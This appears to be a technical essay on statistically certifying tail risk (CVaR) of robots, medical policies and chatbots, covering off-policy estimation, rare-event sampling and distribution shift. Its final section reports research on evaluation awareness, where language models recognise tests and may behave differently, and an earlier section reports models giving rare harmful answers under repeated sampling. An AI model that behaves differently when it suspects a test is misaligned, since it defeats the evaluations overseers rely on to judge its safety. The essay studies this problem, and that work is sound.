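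How much this helps depends on what the model can predict. In the dosing example, slow recovery always follows two low doses, so a perfect model reduces the variance of the estimated probability of slow recovery to zero. But it reduces the variance for the complication by only about 1 percent, because it can't predict which one in a hundred of the patients given two high doses will have the complication. The paper proves that, when each state can occur at only one step, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than the doubly robust one with a perfect model. Models probably do little to reduce the number of records needed when disasters are rare and happen mostly by chance.

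The paper's experiments used episodes of 200 steps in a diabetes simulator and in a grid world where the agent walks beside a slippery cliff. The old policy was a mixture of the new policy and random actions. The doubly robust estimates of the CDF, mean and CVaR were more accurate than those from weighting alone, although with very few records the model alone was sometimes the most accurate. The CVaR covered the worst 25 percent of episodes, so these results provide little evidence about a 1 percent tail.

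The doubly robust estimator performs much better than its guarantee implies. The bound on its CDF error is proportional to the largest single-step ratio raised to the power of the number of steps. In the 100-step example, this bound stays above 1, and so gives no information, until the log has about 2 × 10^27 records. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* calls the bound conservative because it allows for the worst possible model.

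State-based weights avoid the long product by comparing how often the two policies reach each state. They work well for the mean because the mean of a total is the sum of the means at each step. But CVaR depends on how losses combine within an episode, and the 2022 paper left the extension to CDFs for future work. The tester could add the running loss to the state and weight only the final states, but would then have to estimate those weights and bound the error in the estimates.

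### Clipped weights and approximate intervals

Clipping replaces every weight above some cap with the cap. This reduces the variance, but it also lowers the estimated probability of any event, including disasters. Thomas and colleagues use clipped weights to bound a policy's average reward from below. That bound remains valid when the estimate is too low, but an upper bound on tail risk may not.

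The tester can get an upper bound on the probability of a large loss by bounding the probability of a *small* loss from below and subtracting the result from 1. This counts any probability that clipping removes as probability of a large loss, so the bound remains valid. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) likewise transforms the weighted quantities so that clipping gives valid upper and lower bounds.

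If the hospital clips weights at 2, the patients with two high doses count for half of what they should. The estimate then omits about 8 percent of the new policy's probability, and the CVaR bound is 1 however many records there are. Even without clipping, estimating the complication rate through its complement takes about 87 times as many records as estimating it directly. In the cliff experiment, too, estimating the probability of large losses directly gave far more accurate CVaR values than estimating it through the CDF.

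Two other repairs can keep a finite-sample guarantee. Self-normalized weighting divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which keeps the estimated CDF between 0 and 1 but adds some bias. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) provides confidence bounds for this method. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) gives a bound that needs only a finite mean squared weight, so it can be used when the weights have no maximum. When estimating a probability with delta = 0.05, the margin of this second bound is √(19 × E[w²]/n). Certifying a clean log in the dosing example with it would take about 30 million records instead of 11,982.

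The t-test and the bootstrap, which resamples the records to see how much the estimate varies, give much tighter intervals but no guarantee. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on these methods "semi-safe" and tested 95 percent lower bounds on a distribution with a heavy upper tail, similar to that of weighted rewards. The clipped bound made no errors in 100,000 repetitions at each sample size, the bootstrap's error rate stayed around 5 percent, and the t-test was too cautious with small samples.

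These results don't apply to upper bounds on loss, because a heavy upper tail makes the t-test too optimistic for these bounds. A set of 1,000 dosing records has a 67 percent chance of containing no complications. In that case, every bootstrap resample also contains none, and the upper bound is 0.05 when the true CVaR is 0.202.

### Actions, probabilities and causes missing from the log

Reweighting the records cannot correct for an action that the old policy never took. If an episode under the new policy includes such an action with probability m, all such episodes could end in a loss of 1, and the records would not show it. This alone could add m/alpha to the CVaR bound. In the standard case, more than 99.9 percent of the new policy's episodes must therefore contain only actions that the old policy also took. If episodes last 100 steps, the new policy can take an action missing from the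 records in at most about one step in 100,000.

The complement method remains valid here because it counts missing episodes as disasters, but it can't certify anything once m reaches 0.001. Records from several old policies can help if the policies together cover what each one misses. The tester then has to know those policies completely, not just the probabilities they gave to the actions they took.

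Weighting also requires the old policy's action probabilities. An automated system can store them with each record, but doctors don't write down the probability with which they chose a dose. One can estimate these probabilities from the records, but the errors multiply with each step. If the estimates are 1 percent too high for every action in the failed episodes, the weights after 100 steps are only 37 percent of what they should be. Chandak and colleagues say that the guaranteed band no longer applies when the probabilities are estimated, although point estimates and approximate bootstrap intervals remain possible. The doubly robust estimator still approaches the truth as n grows if either the model or the estimated probabilities approach the truth, but this is not a finite-sample guarantee.

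Hidden confounders, which are facts that influenced both the old decisions and the outcomes but are absent from the records, are a worse problem. Suppose half of all patients are frail, which doctors can see but don't record. The doctors give a high dose to 90 percent of robust patients and 10 percent of frail ones, and the dose harms 1 percent of the frail and none of the robust. A new policy that gives everyone a high dose would harm 0.5 percent of patients, for a CVaR of 0.5. In the records, half of all patients received a high dose, so each of their records gets an estimated weight of 2, and the estimated harm rate is 0.1 percent. The estimated CVaR is then 0.1, and more records would make the hospital more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

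If the log contains the probabilities the doctors actually used, the harmed patients have a weight of 10 and the estimate is correct, even though nobody recorded frailty. Chandak and colleagues prove that their method stays valid in this case. Without those probabilities, the tester needs further assumptions about what the confounder could be.

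## Which sampling methods reduce the number of trials?

The hospital had to use whatever records its old policy had produced. A tester with a simulator can choose the conditions of every run, and so create dangerous situations far more often than they occur in use. For rare failures, this can reduce the number of trials needed from a million to a few hundred. But the reduction depends on knowing something about which conditions lead to failure, and if that knowledge is wrong, the estimate can be much too low without any visible sign of the error.

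These methods don't need access to the policy's inner workings. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual setting, in which the system may be too complicated to analyse, but the tester knows and can change the distribution of its inputs.

### Making failures common

Suppose a delivery robot fails, with loss 1, in one of every 10,000 runs. Its CVaR at alpha = 0.01 is 0.01, well within the limit of 0.1. With n ordinary trials, the estimated failure rate has a variance of p × (1 − p)/n, where p is the true rate. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of p takes 999,900 trials.

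Now suppose the robot fails only when there is a spill on the floor. Spills occur in 1 percent of runs, and the robot fails in 1 percent of those. In a simulator, the tester can put a spill in every run and give each failure an importance weight of 0.01, because spills are then 100 times as common as in ordinary runs. Reaching the same precision then takes 9,900 trials.

This is importance sampling by design. The tester draws conditions from a distribution of their own choosing, called the proposal, and averages the weighted failures. If W is again the average weight of the original distribution's failures, the variance of the estimate is

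p × (W − p)/n.

W is 1 under ordinary sampling and 0.01 when every run produces a spill. A good proposal therefore makes every kind of failure much more likely than ordinary sampling does.

The lowest possible W is p. The ideal proposal samples only failures, in their original proportions, so every weight equals p and a single trial gives the exact answer. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) points out that nobody can build this proposal in practice, because it requires knowing which conditions cause failures and knowing p, the number the tester wants to estimate. Practical methods therefore approximate it.

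For graded losses, the tester can apply the same idea to the excess loss over a fixed threshold x. The mean of this excess gives an upper bound on CVaR. The ideal proposal draws each condition in proportion to its original probability times its excess loss, which gives more weight to severe failures than to slight ones.

### Searching for a proposal

The cross-entropy method fits a proposal distribution to the failures seen in trials. The first trials produce almost no failures, so it starts with runs that came close to failing.

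1. Choose a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with an adjustable mean, and start with the original one.
2. Draw a batch of conditions from the current proposal and rank the runs by how close they came to failure.
3. Keep the worst 10 percent, or all the failures if more than 10 percent of the runs failed.
4. Weight the kept runs back to the original distribution and fit the family to them by maximum likelihood. The result is the next proposal.
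5. Repeat until failures are common, then estimate the failure rate from a fresh batch.

The fitting step looks for the member of the family with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal proposal.

For example, suppose a drone crashes if a gust from the left exceeds 3.72 on a scale where gusts follow a standard normal distribution. This happens in one run out of 10,000. In a first batch of 1,000 gusts, the strongest 10 percent are above about 1.28 and average 1.75, so the next proposal has a mean of 1.75. The second batch moves the mean to about 3.32. About a third of the runs in the third batch crash, and the gusts that cause those crashes have a weighted average of 3.96, which becomes the mean of the final proposal. After these 3,000 trials, about 60 percent of runs crash, and about 420 more runs are enough to estimate the crash probability p with a standard error of a tenth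 of p.

Real systems have many more inputs. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to driving software on a simulated 2 km stretch of highway in California. One of six cars ran the software under test, and the other five drove according to models trained on recordings of real traffic. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. The proposal distribution covered about 500 numbers, which set the starting positions, angles and speeds of the cars and, within narrow limits, how the other five drove. Training shifted it toward runs in which the other cars boxed in the tested car and those behind it drove 20 percent faster.

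The learned proposals produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as ordinary sampling, but the saving in trials was less clear. For a policy that relied on lidar, at the strictest threshold, 100,000 weighted runs were as precise as about 250,000 ordinary ones. The search for the proposal had already used 500,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would have been cheaper. For a camera-based policy, the search took only 20,000 runs, and 50,000 weighted runs were worth about 320,000 ordinary ones. (That search reused settings tuned on the lidar policy.)

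O'Kelly and colleagues compared weighted and ordinary estimates for two policies at four thresholds each. The weighted estimate was lower in seven of the eight comparisons, twice by about 2.5 standard errors. This could be chance, since the comparisons for each policy share the same runs, but a proposal that misses some kinds of danger would produce the same pattern.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

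Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, breaks a rare event into more common steps, estimates the probability of each step separately, and multiplies the results. Suppose one run in ten brings a robot within a metre of a person, one in ten of those within half a metre, one in ten of those within ten centimetres, and one in ten of those ends in a collision. The collision rate is 0.1^4, or 0.0001, but each step has a probability of 0.1.

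With N trials at a level, the variance of the estimated step, divided by the step's square, is 9/N. Over four levels this adds up to about 36/N, so a relative error of 10 percent takes 3,600 trials per level, or 14,400 in total. A rate of 10^−8 has eight such levels, which doubles the sum, so each level needs 7,200 trials, or 57,600 in total. Ordinary sampling would need ten billion. The number of trials needed for splitting grows with the square of the number of levels, and therefore with the square of ln(1/p), while the number needed for ordinary sampling grows with 1/p.

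The tester doesn't have to choose the levels. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, study a version that keeps n runs, repeatedly removes the mildest one, and replaces it with a new run that is worse than the one removed. Each replacement multiplies the estimated probability by 1 − 1/n, so it takes about n × ln(1/p) replacements to reach the failure level. For a relative error of e, the total number of runs is about

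((ln(1/p))² + ln(1/p))/e²,

which is 9,400 for p = 0.0001 and e = 0.1. Ignoring the cost of sorting, the formula favours splitting whenever p is below about one in six. The estimate is also unbiased. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) finds that, for large n, levels chosen along the way give the same variance as fixed levels in the best possible places.

Bréhier and colleagues assume that the tester can draw a new, independent run from all those beyond the current level, an assumption they call a severe limitation. In practice, testers copy a surviving run, change its conditions slightly, and keep the change if the run is still bad enough. The copies resemble one another, so a real test needs more runs than the formula gives. Splitting also needs a graded measure that rises before a failure. Distance to a person, for example, doesn't show that a robot is about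 to hit a glass door it can't see.

Splitting can use the length of a language model's answer as its measure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses splitting to estimate how often random prompts lead to extremely long or repetitive answers. A fixed rule turns 200 random numbers into a prompt of 40 tokens (pieces of words), so the tester can alter a prompt slightly by altering the numbers. At each level, the method keeps the worst 100 of 1,000 prompts and generates 900 new ones from them. It needs only prompts and responses, so it also works on commercial models.

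For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and the target was 20,000. The estimated probability of reaching the target was 0.000335, based on 3,700 prompts. The same number of ordinary prompts would be expected to produce only about one such answer. If the prompts at each level were independent, the estimate's relative error would be about 17 percent, and matching that would take about 100,000 ordinary prompts. The real error is probably larger, because the new prompts resemble the old ones. Eshra and colleagues advertise estimates from as few as 200 prompts, but that figure applies only when at least a tenth of prompts lead to the behaviour, so no splitting is needed. The rarer cases took 1,900 to 3,700 prompts.

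In each of four configurations, the average of five runs of the method fell within the 95 percent interval from ordinary sampling. The paper makes no claims about accuracy for much smaller probabilities, and it stresses that the rates describe its artificial prompts, not real use. Changing the rule that generates the prompts moved some estimates by as much as a factor of 100.

### Strata, control variates and cheap trials

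Stratified sampling divides the conditions into groups with known probabilities and fixes the number of trials in each. If each group's number of trials is proportional to its probability, the method removes only the variance that comes from differences between the groups, which is about 1 percent of the total in the spill example.

Giving each group trials in proportion to its probability times the standard deviation of its losses works much better. If the robot fails only in spills, every trial should include a spill, which again cuts the number of trials by a factor of 101. But if it also fails in one in a million runs without a spill, the best split is half and half, and the factor falls to 26, even though 99 percent of failures still involve a spill.

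A control variate is a second quantity that correlates with the loss and has a known mean. Suppose a crude simulator runs the same scenarios as an accurate one. If a batch produces more failures than average in the crude simulator, it probably does in the accurate one too, and the tester can adjust the estimated failure rate downward. With a correlation of r, the best adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − r². If 90 percent of the accurate simulator's failures also occur in the crude one, and 90 percent of the crude simulator's failures also occur in the accurate one, r is about 0.9, so the same precision takes about a fifth as many accurate trials.

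Prediction-powered inference extends this to a cheap quantity whose mean also has to be estimated. The tester runs N cheap trials and n real ones, with the cheap measurement on the real ones as well. The estimate is the average cheap result plus the average difference between real and cheap results, and its variance is

Var(cheap)/N + Var(real − cheap)/n.

If a policy fails in 0.1 percent of runs and the crude simulator is as accurate as before, the simulated and real results differ in only 0.02 percent of runs. The variance per real trial then falls from 0.001 to 0.0002, and the term from the simulated runs is negligible if N is in the millions. The method can also use a machine's rating of a chatbot's answer in place of the simulated result and a human rating in place of the real one. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* uses the method to tune settings when few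 examples have labels.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) fits a statistical model to a small number of runs of the true system and then applies importance sampling to the model. Because the model takes little compute to run, the sampling error can be tiny, but any error in the model's failure predictions carries over into the estimate unless real trials are used to correct it.

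Simulated trials can't reduce the 2,995 real trials needed in the standard case, because a policy could fail in one real run in a thousand in ways that the crude simulator never shows. But they can help a good policy pass. The true failure rate is at most the rate of simulator alarms plus the rate of real failures without an alarm, and the tester can bound these two rates separately. Suppose the policy fails in 0.05 percent of runs, half the permitted rate, and the crude simulator is as accurate as before. With ten million simulated trials and 11,000 real ones, the policy has about an 89 percent chance of passing. A similar chance with real trials alone would require about 25,500 of them.

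### Rare harmful answers from a language model

A chatbot usually picks its words at random, so it may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often this happens. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick them, and had an automatic judge score the answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it was asked once and chose the most likely word at every step. When asked up to 10,000 times with random word choice, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 percent.

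These figures are sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. The much lower result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms don't explain most of the 74 percent, unless the judge wrongly flags Llama's answers more often.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues instead sample from an altered version of the target model that produces harmful answers more often, then reweight those answers using their probabilities under the two models, which can be computed directly. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers, but they are less like the ones the target model would give, so the weights become more uneven. They therefore chose the settings for the alteration by using the cross-entropy method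 on a tenth of the requests.

They report that the estimates need 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match those from brute-force sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities near 0.0001. In tests on flattery and invented facts, with 20 questions for each, the advantage was greatest where the behaviour was rarest.

The evidence is stronger for moderately rare answers than for very rare ones. At a probability of 0.0001, 10,000 brute-force samples contain one harmful answer on average, and a count of one is compatible with any probability from 0.0000025 to 0.00056. The comparison also left out requests for which brute force found nothing. Estimates far below 0.0001 are therefore untested, including one of 5 in a trillion for a request to the model Phi-4. When another language model reworded that request, the estimate rose to 1.5 in a thousand. A low estimate for one wording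 is therefore weak evidence about other wordings. If users will phrase a request in many ways, each trial should use a randomly chosen wording.

Five hundred samples give an estimate of the probability of a harmful answer but do not guarantee a limit on it. Without assumptions about which answers are harmful, showing with 95 percent confidence that this probability is at most 0.0001 takes 29,956 answers from the target model, all of them harmless. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

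### When the proposal misses a failure

Suppose the drone that crashes when a gust from the left exceeds 3.72 also crashes when a gust from the right exceeds 2.88. Gusts that strong from the right occur in 0.2 percent of runs, but the tester doesn't know that they cause crashes. The drone's true CVaR at alpha = 0.01 is 0.21, more than twice the limit. The tester draws gusts from a normal distribution centred on 3.72 and, after about 420 trials, reports a failure rate of 0.0001 with a relative error of 10 percent, which gives a CVaR of 0.01.

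About one draw in 50 billion would be a gust from the right strong enough to cause a crash, and it would have a weight of around a hundred million. The estimate is unbiased because these draws make up for the missing failures when averaged over all possible tests, but no actual test will contain one. The tester can't detect the problem from the standard error, which is calculated only from the weights that appeared.

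Arief and colleagues prove that this happens for two-sided failures of this kind. As the failures become rarer, the estimate settles on the probability of the side the tester knows about, and the apparent error stays small unless the number of trials grows exponentially. In one of their experiments, which had two failure regions, the cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one region. Its estimates were about 50 percent too low, though their apparent error was mostly below 5 percent. Splitting gave estimates that were 30 to 40 percent too low.

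Using a mixture of two normal distributions solved the problem in that experiment. But in another, where failures lay in every direction from the centre of a five-dimensional space, the estimates from mixtures of 25, 50 and 75 distributions were all too low. Adding more distributions reduced the error, but a tester who doesn't know the true answer can't tell how many are enough.

### What restores the guarantee

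The simplest way to limit the weights is to draw some of the trials from the original distribution. If the proposal draws from the original distribution with probability s, no weight can exceed 1/s, wherever the failures are. Because the weights are bounded, the finite-sample methods for bounded losses apply, as they did to the hospital's records.

In the spill example, the tester forces a spill in some trials and draws the rest normally. The table uses the standard case's limit and betting tests that continue until the capital reaches 20. The last column is for a policy that fails at half the permitted rate and only in spills.

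| Share of trials with a forced spill | Largest weight | Clean trials needed | Average trials for the policy with failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 2,995 | 19,500 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 3,328 | 7,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 5,990 | 12,000 |

Forcing a spill in a tenth of the trials adds only 11 percent to the clean-record count, but it more than halves the number for a policy that sometimes fails in spills. Those failures now have small weights, so each one costs the tester little of the betting capital. (The first row uses half stakes. The others use full stakes, so a single failure without a spill would end those tests. The first average is higher than the 17,000 given earlier for half stakes because that test gives up if the capital falls to 0.1, while these tests never give up.)

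None of the clean-record counts is below 2,995, and no design can require fewer trials without knowledge about the failures. Suppose the dangerous conditions are scattered at random, so that each condition has a slightly more than 0.001 chance of causing a failure. Whichever n conditions the tester picks, the probability that all of them are harmless is about 0.999^n, even if the tester uses importance sampling, stratification or splitting.

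Mixing has to apply to whole trials to limit the weights usefully. Angell and colleagues instead blend the altered model with the target model at every token, which only ensures that no answer becomes impossible. With an even blend, each token can double the weight, so a 200-token answer could have a weight of about 10^60. Choosing one of the two models with equal probability for each complete answer would cap the weight at 2.

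The tester needs reliable knowledge of where failures can occur to use fewer than 2,995 trials. If the tester could prove that the robot never fails without a spill, 29 trials with a spill and without a failure would be enough, because the limit then allows failures in up to 10 percent of spills. Such a proof gives an outer approximation, which is a set of conditions certain to contain every failure.

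Arief and colleagues build a certificate from the assumption that making a harmful condition more extreme never makes it safe. Every safe trial therefore proves that all milder conditions are safe. If the gust alone decides the outcome, one safe run in a gust of 3.4 from the left and another from the right would show that the drone can crash in at most 0.07 percent of runs, so two trials would certify the standard case. But if the drone had a resonance that made it crash in gusts between 1.0 and 1.1, the certificate would be false.

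With several inputs, each safe trial shows that a box of milder conditions is also safe, so any failures must lie outside all the boxes. The researchers train a neural network to fit a smoother boundary and shift it until everything it labels safe lies inside the boxes. They then find the most likely point in each part of the remaining region and sample from a proposal distribution that covers all these points. This step estimates the probability of a known region, so it needs no further runs of the system.

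The method gives an upper bound on the failure rate, up to sampling error, but the bound can be loose. In a random-walk experiment, the bounds were up to 2.5 times the true probability. The method also requires light-tailed input distributions and a search that becomes harder as the network grows.

In their driving test, a car followed another whose driver changed speed at random 15 times in a minute. They report that 1,000 simulation runs were enough to assess whether the crash rate was below 10^−8, and that these took about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for ordinary sampling. To support the assumption, they plotted pairs of inputs from the first five of the 15, and the crash region looked as the assumption requires. These plots make the assumption plausible for this simple car-following model but don't prove it, and the upper bound is only as certain as the assumption.

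## When does the guarantee stop holding in deployment?

The guarantee holds only for the distribution that produced the trials. Once a policy is in use, floors get wetter, users change their habits and developers release updates. Small changes like these barely affect the average loss, but they can account for all the risk allowed in a 1 percent tail.

### A shift of one run in a thousand

The total variation distance between two distributions, eta, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the test and deployment distributions are eta apart, CVaR in deployment can exceed CVaR in the test by up to

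B × eta/alpha.

If losses lie between 0 and B, the CVaR in deployment exceeds the test CVaR by at most B × eta/alpha, where eta is the total extra probability that deployment gives to outcomes more common there than in the test. CVaR is the largest mean loss an opponent can produce by multiplying the probabilities of outcomes by up to 1/alpha. The opponent can raise the extra probability to at most eta/alpha, which adds at most B × eta/alpha to the mean loss. The remaining deployment probability nowhere exceeds the test probability, so it contributes at most the test CVaR.

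In the standard case, an eta of 0.001 gives 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, which is the whole limit. A policy with no losses in the test reaches this value if one deployment run in a thousand ends in a collision, perhaps with a glass door that the simulator doesn't contain. These collisions raise the mean loss by only 0.001.

Running more trials doesn't fix this. A billion clean trials would show that the test CVaR is almost zero, but the deployment CVaR could still be 0.1. If the tester knows that eta is below 0.001, they can allow for the shift by certifying a stricter limit in the test. This takes about ln(1/delta)/(c × alpha/B − eta) clean trials, which is 5,990 for an eta of 0.0005 and 29,956 for an eta of 0.0009, but no number of trials is enough if eta is 0.001.

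Shifts that only make familiar conditions more common are easier to handle. If no outcome is more than r times as common in deployment as in the test, the shift and the opponent together can multiply an outcome's weight by at most r/alpha. A guarantee at tail fraction alpha/r in the test therefore also holds at tail fraction alpha in deployment. The tester needs 5,990 clean trials to allow for every hazard becoming twice as common.

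Small changes in the conditions themselves can also be manageable. The Wasserstein distance, rho, is the average distance conditions would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Multi-Agent Regime-Conditioned Diffusion (MARCD) for CVaR-Constrained Portfolio Decisions* (2025) states that if the loss changes by at most K per unit of movement, CVaR changes by at most K × rho/alpha. Suppose the strongest 1 percent of gusts become 0.1 units stronger and the rest stay the same. Then rho is 0.001 and CVaR can rise by 0.1 × K. If every gust becomes 0.001 units stronger instead, rho is the same but CVaR rises by at most 0.001 × K. The bound doesn't help with collisions, because the loss can jump from 0 to 1 when the robot moves a centimetre further.

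CVaR is far more sensitive to distribution shift when the loss has no ceiling. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* shows that when only a moment bound is known, the possible increase in CVaR grows like eta^(lambda/(1+lambda)), and that this rate is unavoidable. If the average squared loss is at most 1, as before, a shift affecting one run in a million can be enough to push CVaR to the limit.

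### Between the simulator and the real robot

Vincent and colleagues define the gap g between simulator and reality as the largest amount by which the simulator's CDF of losses lies above the real one. Thus g includes only changes toward higher losses, and it is never larger than the total variation distance. They then calculate how much confidence remains if the tester ignores the gap.

For a pass-or-fail policy, the gap is the real failure rate minus the simulated one. The next table applies their analysis to three of the earlier tests, for a policy whose real failure rate is just over the permitted 0.1 percent.

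| Test in the simulator | Chance of a false certificate, no gap | Chance of a false certificate, gap of 0.0005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,995 trials, no failures | 5% | 22% |
| About 9,150 trials, up to 4 failures | 5% | 52% |
| About 25,500 trials, up to 17 failures | 5% | 90% |

The largest test is the most fragile because it is good at identifying a policy that fails in 0.05 percent of runs, which is this policy's failure rate in the simulator. Vincent and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between a bound's precision and its robustness. They recommend widening a precise bound by a stated amount rather than using a less precise bound as protection.

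Their CVaR bound uses the DKW margin ε. With a gap of g, the guaranteed error probability becomes

exp(−2n × (ε − g)²).

In the standard case, ε is 0.001 and this bound requires 1.5 million clean trials. A gap g of 0.0005 then lowers the guaranteed confidence from 95 to 53 percent. The underlying inequality requires the resulting error probability to be at most 0.5, which is stricter than the condition printed in the paper. To keep 95 percent confidence despite the gap, the tester replaces ε with ε − g, which raises the number of clean trials to about 6 million.

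VaR is much less sensitive to the gap g. Vincent and colleagues widen the VaR bound by computing it at tail fraction alpha − g instead of alpha. At alpha = 0.01, a gap of 0.0005 raises the minimum number of trials only from 299 to 314.

Vincent and colleagues tested the analysis by changing the spread of a simulated robot's starting positions. For a running robot, the VaR bound's actual confidence never fell below the predicted minimum. For a four-legged robot, they widened the bound on the failure probability by 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15, and it kept its stated confidence whenever the true gap was within that allowance. These allowances would be too large to be useful in the standard case, where even the smallest is five times the tail probability. They acknowledge that the allowance may be hard to choose. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions*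 (2025) uses the same kind of widening to allow for errors in the filter that estimates a robot's state.

Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, treat the problem more generally. They bound the CVaR of a loss X using a different loss Y that is easier to sample. If the CDF of Y is nowhere more than g above that of X, g is below alpha, and neither loss exceeds B, then

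CVaR of X at alpha ≤ (g/alpha) × B + (1 − g/alpha) × CVaR of Y at alpha − g.

As in the DKW bound, losses at the ceiling replace the mildest part of the tail, which here is a fraction g/alpha of the tail. Suppose Policy A has a CVaR of exactly 0.07 in the simulator. By this formula, the bound exceeds 0.1 once the gap is larger than 0.00032, or about one run in 3,200. If the CVaR of Y also has to be estimated from samples, g grows by the DKW margin and the formula becomes another way of writing the widened bound of Vincent and colleagues.

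In their experiment, Pariente and Indelman used a tail fraction of 0.2 and replaced a mixture of five normal distributions with a single normal distribution, cut off at −1 and 1. This made sampling about 3.6 times faster. The theorem requires a known upper limit on the gap between the two distributions, but they estimated the gap by simulating both, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate. They also give a version in which the gap can vary with the size of the loss, which is useful for CVaR because only the gap in the tail matters.

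### Can data put a limit on the shift?

Total variation is the hardest distance to bound from data. Suppose all deployment scenes came from a fixed set of a billion, drawn at random from a simulator with continuously varying conditions. The total variation distance between deployment and the simulator would be 1, its maximum, but a deployment sample of realistic size would look the same as one from the simulator. Without further assumptions, no practical amount of data can rule out a distance of 1.

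The gap between loss CDFs is easier to bound, but the tester needs losses from real runs. Even if the simulator's CDF is known exactly, bounding the gap to within 0.0005 with the DKW inequality takes about 6 million real runs. The tester needs fewer if each real run can be recreated in the simulator. Then 5,990 pairs with no disagreement show with 95 percent confidence that the outcomes differ in at most 0.05 percent of runs. But 2,995 clean real runs would certify the limit without a simulator.

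Recording conditions can be cheaper than running the policy. For example, cameras could film the warehouse while staff make the deliveries. If 5,990 randomly chosen scenes all fall within the range the simulator covers, then probably no more than 0.05 percent of all scenes fall outside it. This check applies only to features the cameras record, and it doesn't show that the simulated robot responds to them as the real one would.

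### Trials that repeat one another

Vincent and colleagues also assume that no memory or drift connects successive runs. Suppose a tester gives a chatbot 599 prompts, five times each, and gets 2,995 clean trials. If the prompt alone determines whether the answer is harmful, the repeats add no information, and the trials support a CVaR limit of about 0.5 instead of 0.1. A chatbot that fails on one prompt in a thousand, which is exactly at the 0.1 limit, would then pass the test 55 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. The tester can avoid this by drawing a new prompt for every trial.

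Shared software causes a similar problem in deployment. Suppose a company's 1,000 robots each make one run a day and each fails in 0.1 percent of runs. If they fail independently, the worst 1 percent of days average about 4.4 failures. If a faulty map server makes them all fail together on one day in a thousand, the worst 1 percent of days average 100 failures. The CVaR of a single run is 0.1 in both cases, so a certificate for single runs doesn't limit the number of failures on a bad day.

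### Users, updates and judges

Users can search for failures. Suppose one prompt in a million always makes a chatbot give a dangerous answer. With ordinary users, its CVaR at alpha = 0.01 is 0.0001. If someone publishes one of these prompts and it starts to appear in one conversation in a thousand, CVaR rises to 0.1. Repeated attempts can also raise CVaR, even if nobody shares a prompt. If a chatbot fails in 0.05 percent of independent responses, a user who asks 100 times per session gets at least one failure in 4.9 percent of sessions. If the loss for each session is that of its worst answer, CVaR is 1.

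An update creates a new policy. If it changes the outcome in one run in a thousand, those changes alone can raise the failure rate to a limit of one in a thousand, however low the rate certified for the old policy. Certifying a new version every week, with 95 percent confidence for each version separately, takes at least 155,740 failure-free trials a year. For 95 percent confidence that no false certificate is issued all year, each version needs 6,944 failure-free trials, or about 361,000 in total.

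Errors by the judge that scores the trials can also be multiplied by up to 1/alpha. If a judge is right about 99.9 percent of answers, but all its errors are harmful answers that it scores as harmless, the recorded CVaR can be 0 when the true one is 0.1.

More trials can make up for random misses by the judge. If it misses a random 20 percent of harmful answers, 3,744 clean trials are enough, compared with 2,995 for a perfect judge. A type of harm that the judge always misses is a greater danger, because more trials won't reveal it. People can check a random sample of the answers that the judge passed, but showing that it misses harm in at most 0.1 percent of all answers takes about 2,995 checks. If people rated that many answers directly and found no harm, their ratings would certify the limit without the judge.

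Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two judges that each overlook 10 percent of harmful answers will both overlook 1 percent if their errors are independent, but up to 10 percent if they tend to miss the same answers. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about Anthropic's alignment assessment, in which the evaluators came largely from the same model family.

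### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If the model also behaves differently when it recognises a test, the assumption that tests and deployment have the same distribution fails. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models and found that all of them internally distinguish evaluation from deployment. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a likely reason is that developers train their models on evaluations.

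Measured rates of evaluation awareness vary with the method. Longterm Wiki's *Evaluation Awareness*, a secondary source, gives detection rates of 58 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and 22 percent for Claude Opus 4.1. It also summarizes Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, for which researchers looked at internal activations instead of written reasoning. In about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, they found signs that the model considered it might be in a test. Counting only what a model writes can miss many cases. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 shows evaluation awareness at significant rates and that this awareness is "not always verbalized". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that verbalization rates may be unreliable.

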